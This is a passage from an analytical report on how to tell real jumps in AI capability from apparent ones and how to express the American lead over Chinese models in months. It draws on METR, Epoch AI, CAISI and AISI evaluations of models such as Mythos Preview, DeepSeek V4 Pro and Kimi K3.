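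Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what was happening inside a similar network. It had learned to add by turning numbers into angles and rotating around a circle. Once the researchers knew this, they could measure how much of the method was present at each point in training:

- By epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network had memorised the examples.
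- From then until epoch 9,400, it gradually built the general method, while its score on new examples stayed poor.
- Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, it shed the memorised answers, and only then did the score jump.

In this case the score changed suddenly after a long, gradual change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they needed the finished network to know what to look for. Both problems make it harder to use changes inside a model as an early warning. The second problem is common, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models.

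Grokking also depends heavily on the training conditions. In *Progress measures for grokking*, the delay disappeared when the network had enough data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Large language models usually see so much varied text that they do not memorise most of it, so the long delay in these tiny networks is a poor guide to how large models learn overall.

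Sudden changes do occur in ordinary language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 models and found that those with more than one layer formed "induction heads" early in training. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a text has already mentioned "Scott Bessent", for example, they make "Bessent" more likely after the next "Scott". As these heads formed, the models quickly became much better at using earlier text, and the overall loss curve had a small bump. In a controlled experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the same kind of circuit formed.

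These changes happen within one training run, whereas a scaling chart compares finished models, so they don't imply that a large model's overall score should jump. If every model forms induction heads early in training, all the finished models have them and the chart has no step.

An overall score also combines many skills, so it can rise smoothly even if each skill is learned all at once. On a test of 1,000 skills worth 0.1 points each, for example, the total climbs steadily if larger models pick up a few more skills with every increase in compute. Baherwani and colleagues think this is probably why overall loss falls so evenly. But the rise is smooth only if models learn the skills at different amounts of compute. In Du's experiments, scores on four tests began to rise at the same loss, which suggests that some skills may share a bottleneck, and scores on a test made up mainly of such skills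 could still rise suddenly.

### Four checks on a claimed jump

The experiments above suggest four checks. The table shows what to expect from a real step and from an apparent one.

| Check | Result if the step is real | Result if the step is only apparent |
|---|---|---|
| Change the metric, for example by counting correct steps | The new score is also flat and then rises at the same model size | The new score rises steadily, even among models that had scored zero |
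| Add models of intermediate size | The change stays confined to a narrow range of sizes | The new results fill the gap with a slope |
| Repeat the training with new seeds | Almost all runs fail below a certain size and almost all succeed above it | Some runs succeed and others fail at the same size, and the share of successes rises gradually |
| Test at finer levels of difficulty, with more questions | Each level goes from failure to success within a narrow range of sizes | Smaller models solve the easier versions, and success falls smoothly as tasks get longer |

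No single check is conclusive. After changing the metric, it helps to calculate how large a jump the scoring could have caused. If accuracy per step rose from 0.80 to 0.90, the ten-step formula predicts a rise in whole-task success from 11% to 35%, so the scoring explains a jump of that size. If accuracy per step rose only from 0.80 to 0.81, the formula predicts 12%, so a jump to 60% would need another cause. Real mistakes are not fully independent, so a small mismatch with the formula means little.

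Developers often leave large gaps between model sizes, so testing sizes in between can help show whether a jump is real. The PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so an apparent jump between the last two could be a gradual rise over an almost ninefold increase in size. Wei replied that the score would still be flat below some size, and that extrapolating from the flat part would not predict the rise. That is true, but a decision-maker may care whether the rise takes a 10% increase in size or a ninefold one.

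If the seed check shows results split into two clusters, the jump in any one model may be real even though the claim that models gain the ability at a certain scale is wrong. A rival with less compute might then get the same ability from a lucky training run.

On difficult tasks, the aim is to measure success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 10,000 will both usually score zero on a single try. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil that can tell such models apart, and reports that with this method, results from smaller models can predict a larger model's chance of solving a problem. It also describes training smaller models further on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale and so gives some warning.

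*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the wording of the questions and removing any worked examples from them, in case the jump reflects a better response to one style of question. A jump may also be a chance result that someone picked out from many tasks. BIG-Bench has over 200 tasks, so if each had a 1% chance of showing a false jump, about two would show one. Repeating the test with new questions is an easy way to check whether the jump was due to chance.

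Outsiders with access to the models can change the metric and the difficulty of the test, but usually only the developer can train models of intermediate size or repeat a training run with new random seeds. Mythos Preview was unreleased, so the public could not run even the easier checks. Comparing it with the previous released model is no substitute, because two data points can't show whether ability jumped or rose steadily.

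### Smooth progress across a practical threshold

A jump that fails all of these checks can still matter a great deal. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period. Barak adds that many real tasks are chains of smaller ones, and that people may not know how to break them down until someone has solved them. In that case, nobody can measure the accuracy of each step in advance.

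A practical threshold is the level at which an ability becomes good enough for a particular use. Suppose breaking into a system takes ten steps, and an attacker will try only if the attempt works at least half the time. The model then needs to get about 93% of steps right. Improving from 92% to 94% raises the chance of success from 43% to 54%, which changes the attacker's decision even though the model has not suddenly improved. Defenders could see this coming if they tracked accuracy per step, but it would seem sudden if they waited for the first successful attack.

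The threshold also depends on the consequences of a failure. If an attacker can make 20 independent attempts at a 10-step task and check each one, a model that gets only 80% of steps right has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure would alert the defenders, the model needs to get about 99% of steps right for the same chance of success. Two models can therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold for one use and on the same side for another.

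## Testing whether progress over time has jumped or sped up

When officials say that AI has jumped, they usually mean that a new model is much better than the last one. This is a claim about progress over time, not about the returns to compute.

Progress can seem to have jumped or sped up for three reasons. It may be steady but look jumpy because developers release models months apart. It may jump above the trend once and then continue at the old rate. Or the rate itself may rise and stay higher, which is a trend break. In the invented scores below, a developer releases a model every four months, and the old trend is 12 points a year.

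| Month | Steady trend | One-off jump | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 8 | 108 | 114 | 114 |
| 12 | 112 | 118 | 124 |
| 16 | 116 | 122 | 134 |

The one-off jump and the trend break give the same score at month 8, so we can distinguish them only by looking at later releases. When Bessent spoke, no release had yet followed Mythos Preview. Steady progress can also look like a jump. If the developer in the table had skipped the release at month 8, its next model would have gained 8 points instead of 4 without any change in the pace of progress.

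### Sizing a jump by how early it came

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years early it came. It divides the gain by the earlier rate of progress, then subtracts the time since the previous record. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. The jump at month 8 in the table is 10 months of progress in 4, so it came 6 months early.

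AI Impacts applied this to 38 trends in the history of technology and found jumps of more than ten years in 20 of them. Twelve of the trends had a jump of at least a century that also clearly departed from a well-established trend, and ten events accounted for all of these larger jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive, though they didn't clearly improve the energy released per dollar. The group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a normal rate. Two of its AI trends, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the errors of image-recognition systems around 2012, had no jump of ten years.

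The size of a jump depends on which curve the analyst extends. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already bending upwards. Progress can also speed up after a jump. In 1987 a new material raised the highest temperature at which superconductors work by 140 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

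A ten-year threshold is too coarse for language models, which have existed in their present form for less than a decade. But the same calculation works in months, as long as there is a trend to measure against.

### The speed-up of 2024

One widely used trend comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each of its tasks, which are mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the later figures, METR had also noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points for it.

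In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, dropped flawed ones and changed its testing software. This cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though models had not improved any faster than before. The new version is probably better, but comparing a horizon from the old tests with one from the new could create an apparent speed-up or hide a real one.

METR's horizons are also too imprecise to show a jump of a few months in a single model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range was 2.3 times the central estimate, even after the revision. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress. METR measured human working time for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

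Epoch AI found a speed-up at about the same time on its capability index, where the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. The 8-point rate is less reliable than the 15-point rate because it is based partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI considers highly uncertain.

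An analyst who looks at a chart before choosing where to test for a break will find breaks too easily. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a break by luck, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of showing at least one. Tests of ten dates on the same chart share data, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test, measuring how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a particular date, to the early data. They measured each curve's error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They did this for four measures: Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

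On the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for models that reason in steps and one for models that do not. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. By this test, progress made a one-off jump in 2024 and then continued at a faster rate. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Sorting the models into two groups also relied partly on hindsight.

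The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch AI notes that developers were also expanding reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute per answer over roughly the same months.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. It also had only about a year of earlier data, so the test could have missed a break. But the three measures that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement among three independent measures would be.

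### How far above the trend Mythos Preview was

In the documentation it published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether the rate of progress had changed. It used its own version of Epoch AI's index, built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It plotted each Claude model that had set a new company record, then fitted one line up to a chosen date and another after it. It divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change.

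The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models marked the bend. A range this wide is normal with so few points. In the table at the start of this section, the one-off jump at month 8 gives a ratio of 2.5 if the analyst puts the bend at month 4, and 1.75 if the bend is at month 0 and earlier releases followed the old trend. Progress in that column has not sped up permanently, so neither ratio is evidence of a lasting speed-up.

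Anthropic left out groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the bend survived. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue, and it credited the gains it could identify to its human researchers.

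Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which left a large margin of error on its score.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, at most a few weeks later, it extended the straight line through its earlier record-setting models, whose scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the normal error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so **Mythos Preview came about five months early** by AI Impacts' method.

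Five months would barely register in the history of technology, but it is about as long as the entire American lead that Bessent claimed.

The size of the jump also depends on the date used. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Using the earlier date would make the model about six and a half months early instead of five. The comparison would be fair only if the other models were also dated by internal access, and Anthropic has not generally published those dates.

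The same analysis put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's public index, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. At 14 points a year, that range covers about seven months of progress, which is more than the jump itself. The analysis also put Anthropic's rate of improvement at 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18.1 without it. A slope that changes this much with one uncertain point is a poor basis for a forecast.

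### The jump in cyber ability

The five months measured on a general index may understate the change in Mythos Preview's cyber ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, runs its own cyber tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023.

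That ranks the jump against earlier ones but doesn't give its size in months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, in data up to October 2025, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling at least every eight months or so. At an eight-month doubling time, a model that completed tasks twice as long as expected would be eight months early, and one that completed tasks four times as long would be sixteen months early. If the doubling time were five months, the same models would be five and ten months early.

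The evidence is not good enough to say how far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview is, if at all. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of the model's test results, found the cyber evidence compatible with anything from "exactly on-trend" to "several months ahead". AISI saw a more dramatic result on one of its simulated attacks, a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in at least one of ten attempts. But completing every step is an all-or-nothing score, which can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

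A jump can be both the largest on record and roughly on trend. When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined, so the latest jump is often the largest in absolute terms. Whether a jump is unusual depends on how it compares with the trend, which AISI's statement does not establish.

Whatever the size of the cyber jump, OpenAI made a comparable advance with GPT-5.5 in the same month, before Bessent predicted one in May. Matching Mythos Preview's general score took longer. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, did not surpass Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is weak evidence of how easily other companies could catch up, because it also came from Anthropic and may have been a smaller model trained from Mythos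 Preview. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the best open-weight model it had tested by July performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which predates the jump.

### Evidence from later in 2026

By the autumn there were enough new models to ask whether Mythos Preview had been a one-off. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

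Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks. The 1.4 estimate is probably the better guide to a national lead, since the American frontier is the best model from any American company.

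A single jump might explain part of this. If Anthropic's old trend had continued and a one-time jump had added 5.8 points, the year's gain would have been about 19 points instead of 13.6, or 1.4 times the old rate. If the jump came in the middle of the year, a fitted line could show a ratio of about 1.6. Both ratios are below METR's central estimate, though the second is within its range.

The better evidence against a one-off jump comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the trend jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are added, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic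 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's public tests have limits too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The laboratory's internal capability index for its own models had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

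The two companies' findings don't necessarily conflict. Their indices, models and histories differ, and one laboratory can speed up while another does not. Google's account may also have changed since. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in late November that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in its recent progress. This is compatible with a steady index if the help made up for gains getting harder to find. The interview is weaker evidence about the rate of progress than a measured trend.

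As Google's explanation for Argon suggests, a developer can beat the calendar trend once by spending next year's compute budget on this year's model, and the trend alone can't show that this happened. To stay on a steeper line, the developer has to keep increasing its compute faster than before or find another source of gains.

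## Calculating a lead in months

On a chart of capability against time, each country's best models trace a rising curve. The vertical distance between the two curves is a lead in points, and the horizontal distance is a lead in months. To calculate the horizontal distance, an analyst has to:

1. choose a measure of capability that covers both countries' models, including the leader's older ones
2. score both sides' best models on it under the same conditions
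3. find the date when the leader passed the follower's present score
4. count the months since then.

Suppose the leader's best model scored 60 in May and 75 in December, and the follower's best model scored 60 in December. The lead in December is then 15 points, or seven months.

Nobody can convert a gap in points into time without the older scores. This limited the early reports of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models and is now called CAISSI. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but this doesn't show how many months ahead the American model was.

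### Looking back and looking forward

This procedure gives the backward-looking lag, which relies only on models that already exist. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that the forward-looking lag also depends on assumptions about future compute, talent and how much AI will speed up its own development.

If both curves are roughly straight, the two measures are:

Backward-looking lag = gap in points / leader's past monthly gain

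Forward-looking lag = gap in points / follower's future monthly gain

If the leader is 12 points ahead and has been gaining 2 points a month, the backward-looking lag is six months. The forward-looking lag is also six months if the follower gains 2 points a month from now on. If the follower gains 1.5 points a month, the forward-looking lag is eight months, and at 3 points a month it is four months.

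A backward-looking lag also shows what the right forecast would have been, but too late to be useful. If an American model comes out in August and a Chinese model first matches it the following April, then the forward-looking lag in August was eight months. The forward-looking lag in April may be different.

### Putting models on one scale

Developers and testers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, so old and new models have often taken different tests. Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers. They solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

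CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. In its version, the chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance rises to 73% when θ is higher than δ by 1, and to 88% when it is higher by 2. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit its whole table of results.

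The formula is simpler when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a chess-style scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten and a 200-point lead multiplies them by about three.

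Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), adds another number to the formula. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's place on the index, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML. An 8-point lead therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 5.4 on ARC-AGI and only 1.9 on WeirdML. On CAISI's scale, a given lead multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

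Epoch AI fits whole benchmark scores, while CAISI fits results on individual tasks. CAISI also runs the tests itself, with the same agent software for every model and a fixed token budget for each of its main agent benchmarks. The two scales also have different units, so a CAISI score of 800 has no direct equivalent on Epoch AI's index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

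In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier. The table gives its results for V4 Pro and two American models.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
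| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
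| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points. If every 200 points triples the odds of success, the odds ratio is 3^(460/200), or about 12. The more exact figure, a tenfold increase for every 400 points, gives about 14. GPT-5.5 should then succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

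The odds ratio looks much smaller on whole benchmarks. On the hacking challenges, 71% against 32% is an odds ratio of only about 5, partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro solved three tasks 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, it would average 50%. With 14 times the odds on each, GPT-5.5 would solve them 61%, 93% and 99% of the time, for an average of 84%. The odds ratio between those averages is between 5 and 6.

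To convert the gap into months, CAISI looked for an older American model at V4 Pro's level and found GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. GPT-5.5 came out in late April, so if GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in eight months, or about 57 points a month.

At that pace, the margin of 28 points on V4 Pro's score equals half a month. If GPT-5's score has a similar margin, the combined margin is about 40 points (the square root of 28² + 28²), or 0.7 months. Progress was uneven, though. Opus 4.6's score of 999 in early February suggests a pace of only about 33 points a month in the half-year after GPT-5. At that slower pace, 40 points equals 1.2 months. At either pace, measurement error of this kind is too small to reduce a lead of eight months to two.

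### Why the choice of benchmarks matters more

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The six-month disagreement is more than eight times the 0.7-month margin of error.

Most of it comes from the top three benchmarks in CAISI's table, which DeepSeek's report had left out. On those, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. On the bottom six, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 four times and trails by one point and five points on the other two. Anyone who looked only at those six would put V4 Pro about level with a model less than three months older, much as DeepSeek did.

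Those three benchmarks also carry half the total weight, though the table has nine. CAISI weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. The hacking challenges and the abstract puzzles are each the only current benchmark in their domain, so each counts for a fifth. PortBench is one of two in software engineering, so it counts for a tenth.

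There are good reasons to take them seriously. The three mathematics tests are too easy to separate these models. GPT-5.4 mini scored 250 points below Opus 4.6 overall but was within two percentage points of it on all three. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so it is harder for developers to train on the questions.

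V4 Pro's weakness on these tests has two possible explanations. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to well-known public tests, in which case its public scores exaggerate its ability. Or the model may be good at answering questions and worse at long tasks that require using tools. The hacking challenges come from a public platform, so test secrecy alone can't explain the result. An earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, showed a similar pattern when CAISI (2025) tested it. It scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, compared with GPT-5's 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%.

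Eight months is probably the better estimate for hacking or automated software work, while DeepSeek's two months may be closer for answering science questions.

### Criticisms of the method

The main statistical criticisms apply to item response theory in general, including CAISI's use of it. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. An exam board may have thousands of test-takers, while CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, many of them successive versions from the same few companies.

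Using a single scale also assumes that ability is one thing. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four abilities instead, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. V4 Pro, for example, equals Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but not at hacking, although under CAISI's formula it should equal it at both. Its overall score of 800 is a compromise between the two levels of performance, and the margin of 28 points does not show how far apart they are. The margin does widen when there is less data, as it did for the later Kimi K3, whose cyber score in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came from one benchmark.

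CAISI is not neutral either. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". DeepSeek has an interest in showing the opposite. Choosing the benchmarks in advance protects against picking favourable results, but outsiders can't rerun a private test like PortBench.

CAISI has not answered these critics directly, though its reports contain partial replies. It says it chose the one-number formula for "its simplicity and strong predictive performance", and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out errors in its setup. Its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), partly separated skills by fitting one scale for overall ability and another for cyber. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.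 In cyber it was similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The estimated American lead fell from eight months to six between the two reports, but this doesn't show that the lead shrank, because the July report no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had been furthest behind. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro describes a lead that tends to be about eight months, and a steady lag in months means that the follower is keeping pace. The Decoder's May article *China is falling behind in the AI race* wrongly presented the evaluation as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. On cyber tasks alone, AISI found that leading open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and that the lag had narrowed to 4 to 7 months for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

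### Handling the gaps between releases

V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, but usually no older American model has quite the same score as the new Chinese one. In that case, an analyst can use the American model with the next higher score, the one with the next lower score, or a trend line.

For example, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The scores below come from data that Epoch AI published with its estimate of the open-weight lag. For simplicity, the example leaves out GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive variant of GPT-5.

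| Method | American reference point | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest model above | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Line between the two models | Reaches 151.6 in late September 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Nearest model below | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |

Measuring from the leader's nearest model above the follower's level gives the shortest lag. That model's release date is when the public frontier passed the follower, but the leader's laboratories may have reached the follower's level some time before. Measuring from the nearest model below gives the longest lag, because on that date the leader had not yet released anything as good as the follower's model. When releases are far apart, the two estimates can differ by as much as the lead itself.

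A trend line gives an answer in between and depends less on any one release date. CAISI fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models since OpenAI's o1. This works well if progress has been steady. If progress has sped up, the line can give a date that is too early or too late for when the leader passed the follower's level.

The rule for near-ties can matter just as much. GLM-5.1, a leading Chinese model that came out a week before Bessent's remarks of 14 April, scored 149.94 on the same index. GPT-5 scored 150.00, a meaningless difference of 0.06 points. If that difference counts, America passed GLM-5.1's level on 7 August 2025, and its lead was about eight months on the day Bessent spoke. If scores within one point count as equal, the first clearly better American model is Gemini 3 Pro, and the lead was about five months. **Bessent's figure of three to six months fits only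 the second calculation**, though both use the same index and the same day.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI used the one-point rule to estimate the Chinese lag from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model so far and counted how long the United States had had a better one. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It reached fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

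Part of that range comes from the timing of releases. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model cuts it. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months and is six months behind on each release day. Its lag grows to ten months just before each new release and averages eight. CAISI measured V4 Pro soon after its release, when the lag is usually near its lowest, so its eight-month figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's seven-month average. An official can make the lead look shorter by quoting the lag on a release day, or longer by quoting it from the day before.

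Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models, which are commonly used as a stand-in for Chinese models, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month estimate uses a lenient rule for ties. Epoch AI redrew its benchmark results at random many times, recalculated every model's score each time, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year.

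Under the lenient rule, noisier scores shorten the estimated lag, because a weaker model more often comes out ahead by luck. Six months is therefore probably a better estimate than four of how long the open models actually took to match the closed ones.

Even six months may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

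## Why estimates for the same model differ by months

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 concluded in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Chinese models had not caught up and were not on course to. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six.

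| Measure | Method | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Nearest American models above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI's index (preliminary) | Nearest American models above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index (preliminary) | Trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Mowshowitz's judgement | Weighing all the evidence | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

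The first four rows all come from scaling01, so the differences between them can't be due to one analyst favouring America and another China.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines its results into a weighted average. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) reports that K3 scored 57 on this average and came third. Claude Fable 5, which scored higher, came out 37 days before K3, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored lower, came out 49 days before it. Those two gaps give the range of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

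Epoch AI had not yet scored K3 on its own index, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 from the available results. That puts K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March. The 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2 covers nearly four months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, so a final score could move the estimate by a month or two. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says Epoch AI has also adopted a new statistical model for the index that gives better-justified margins of error.

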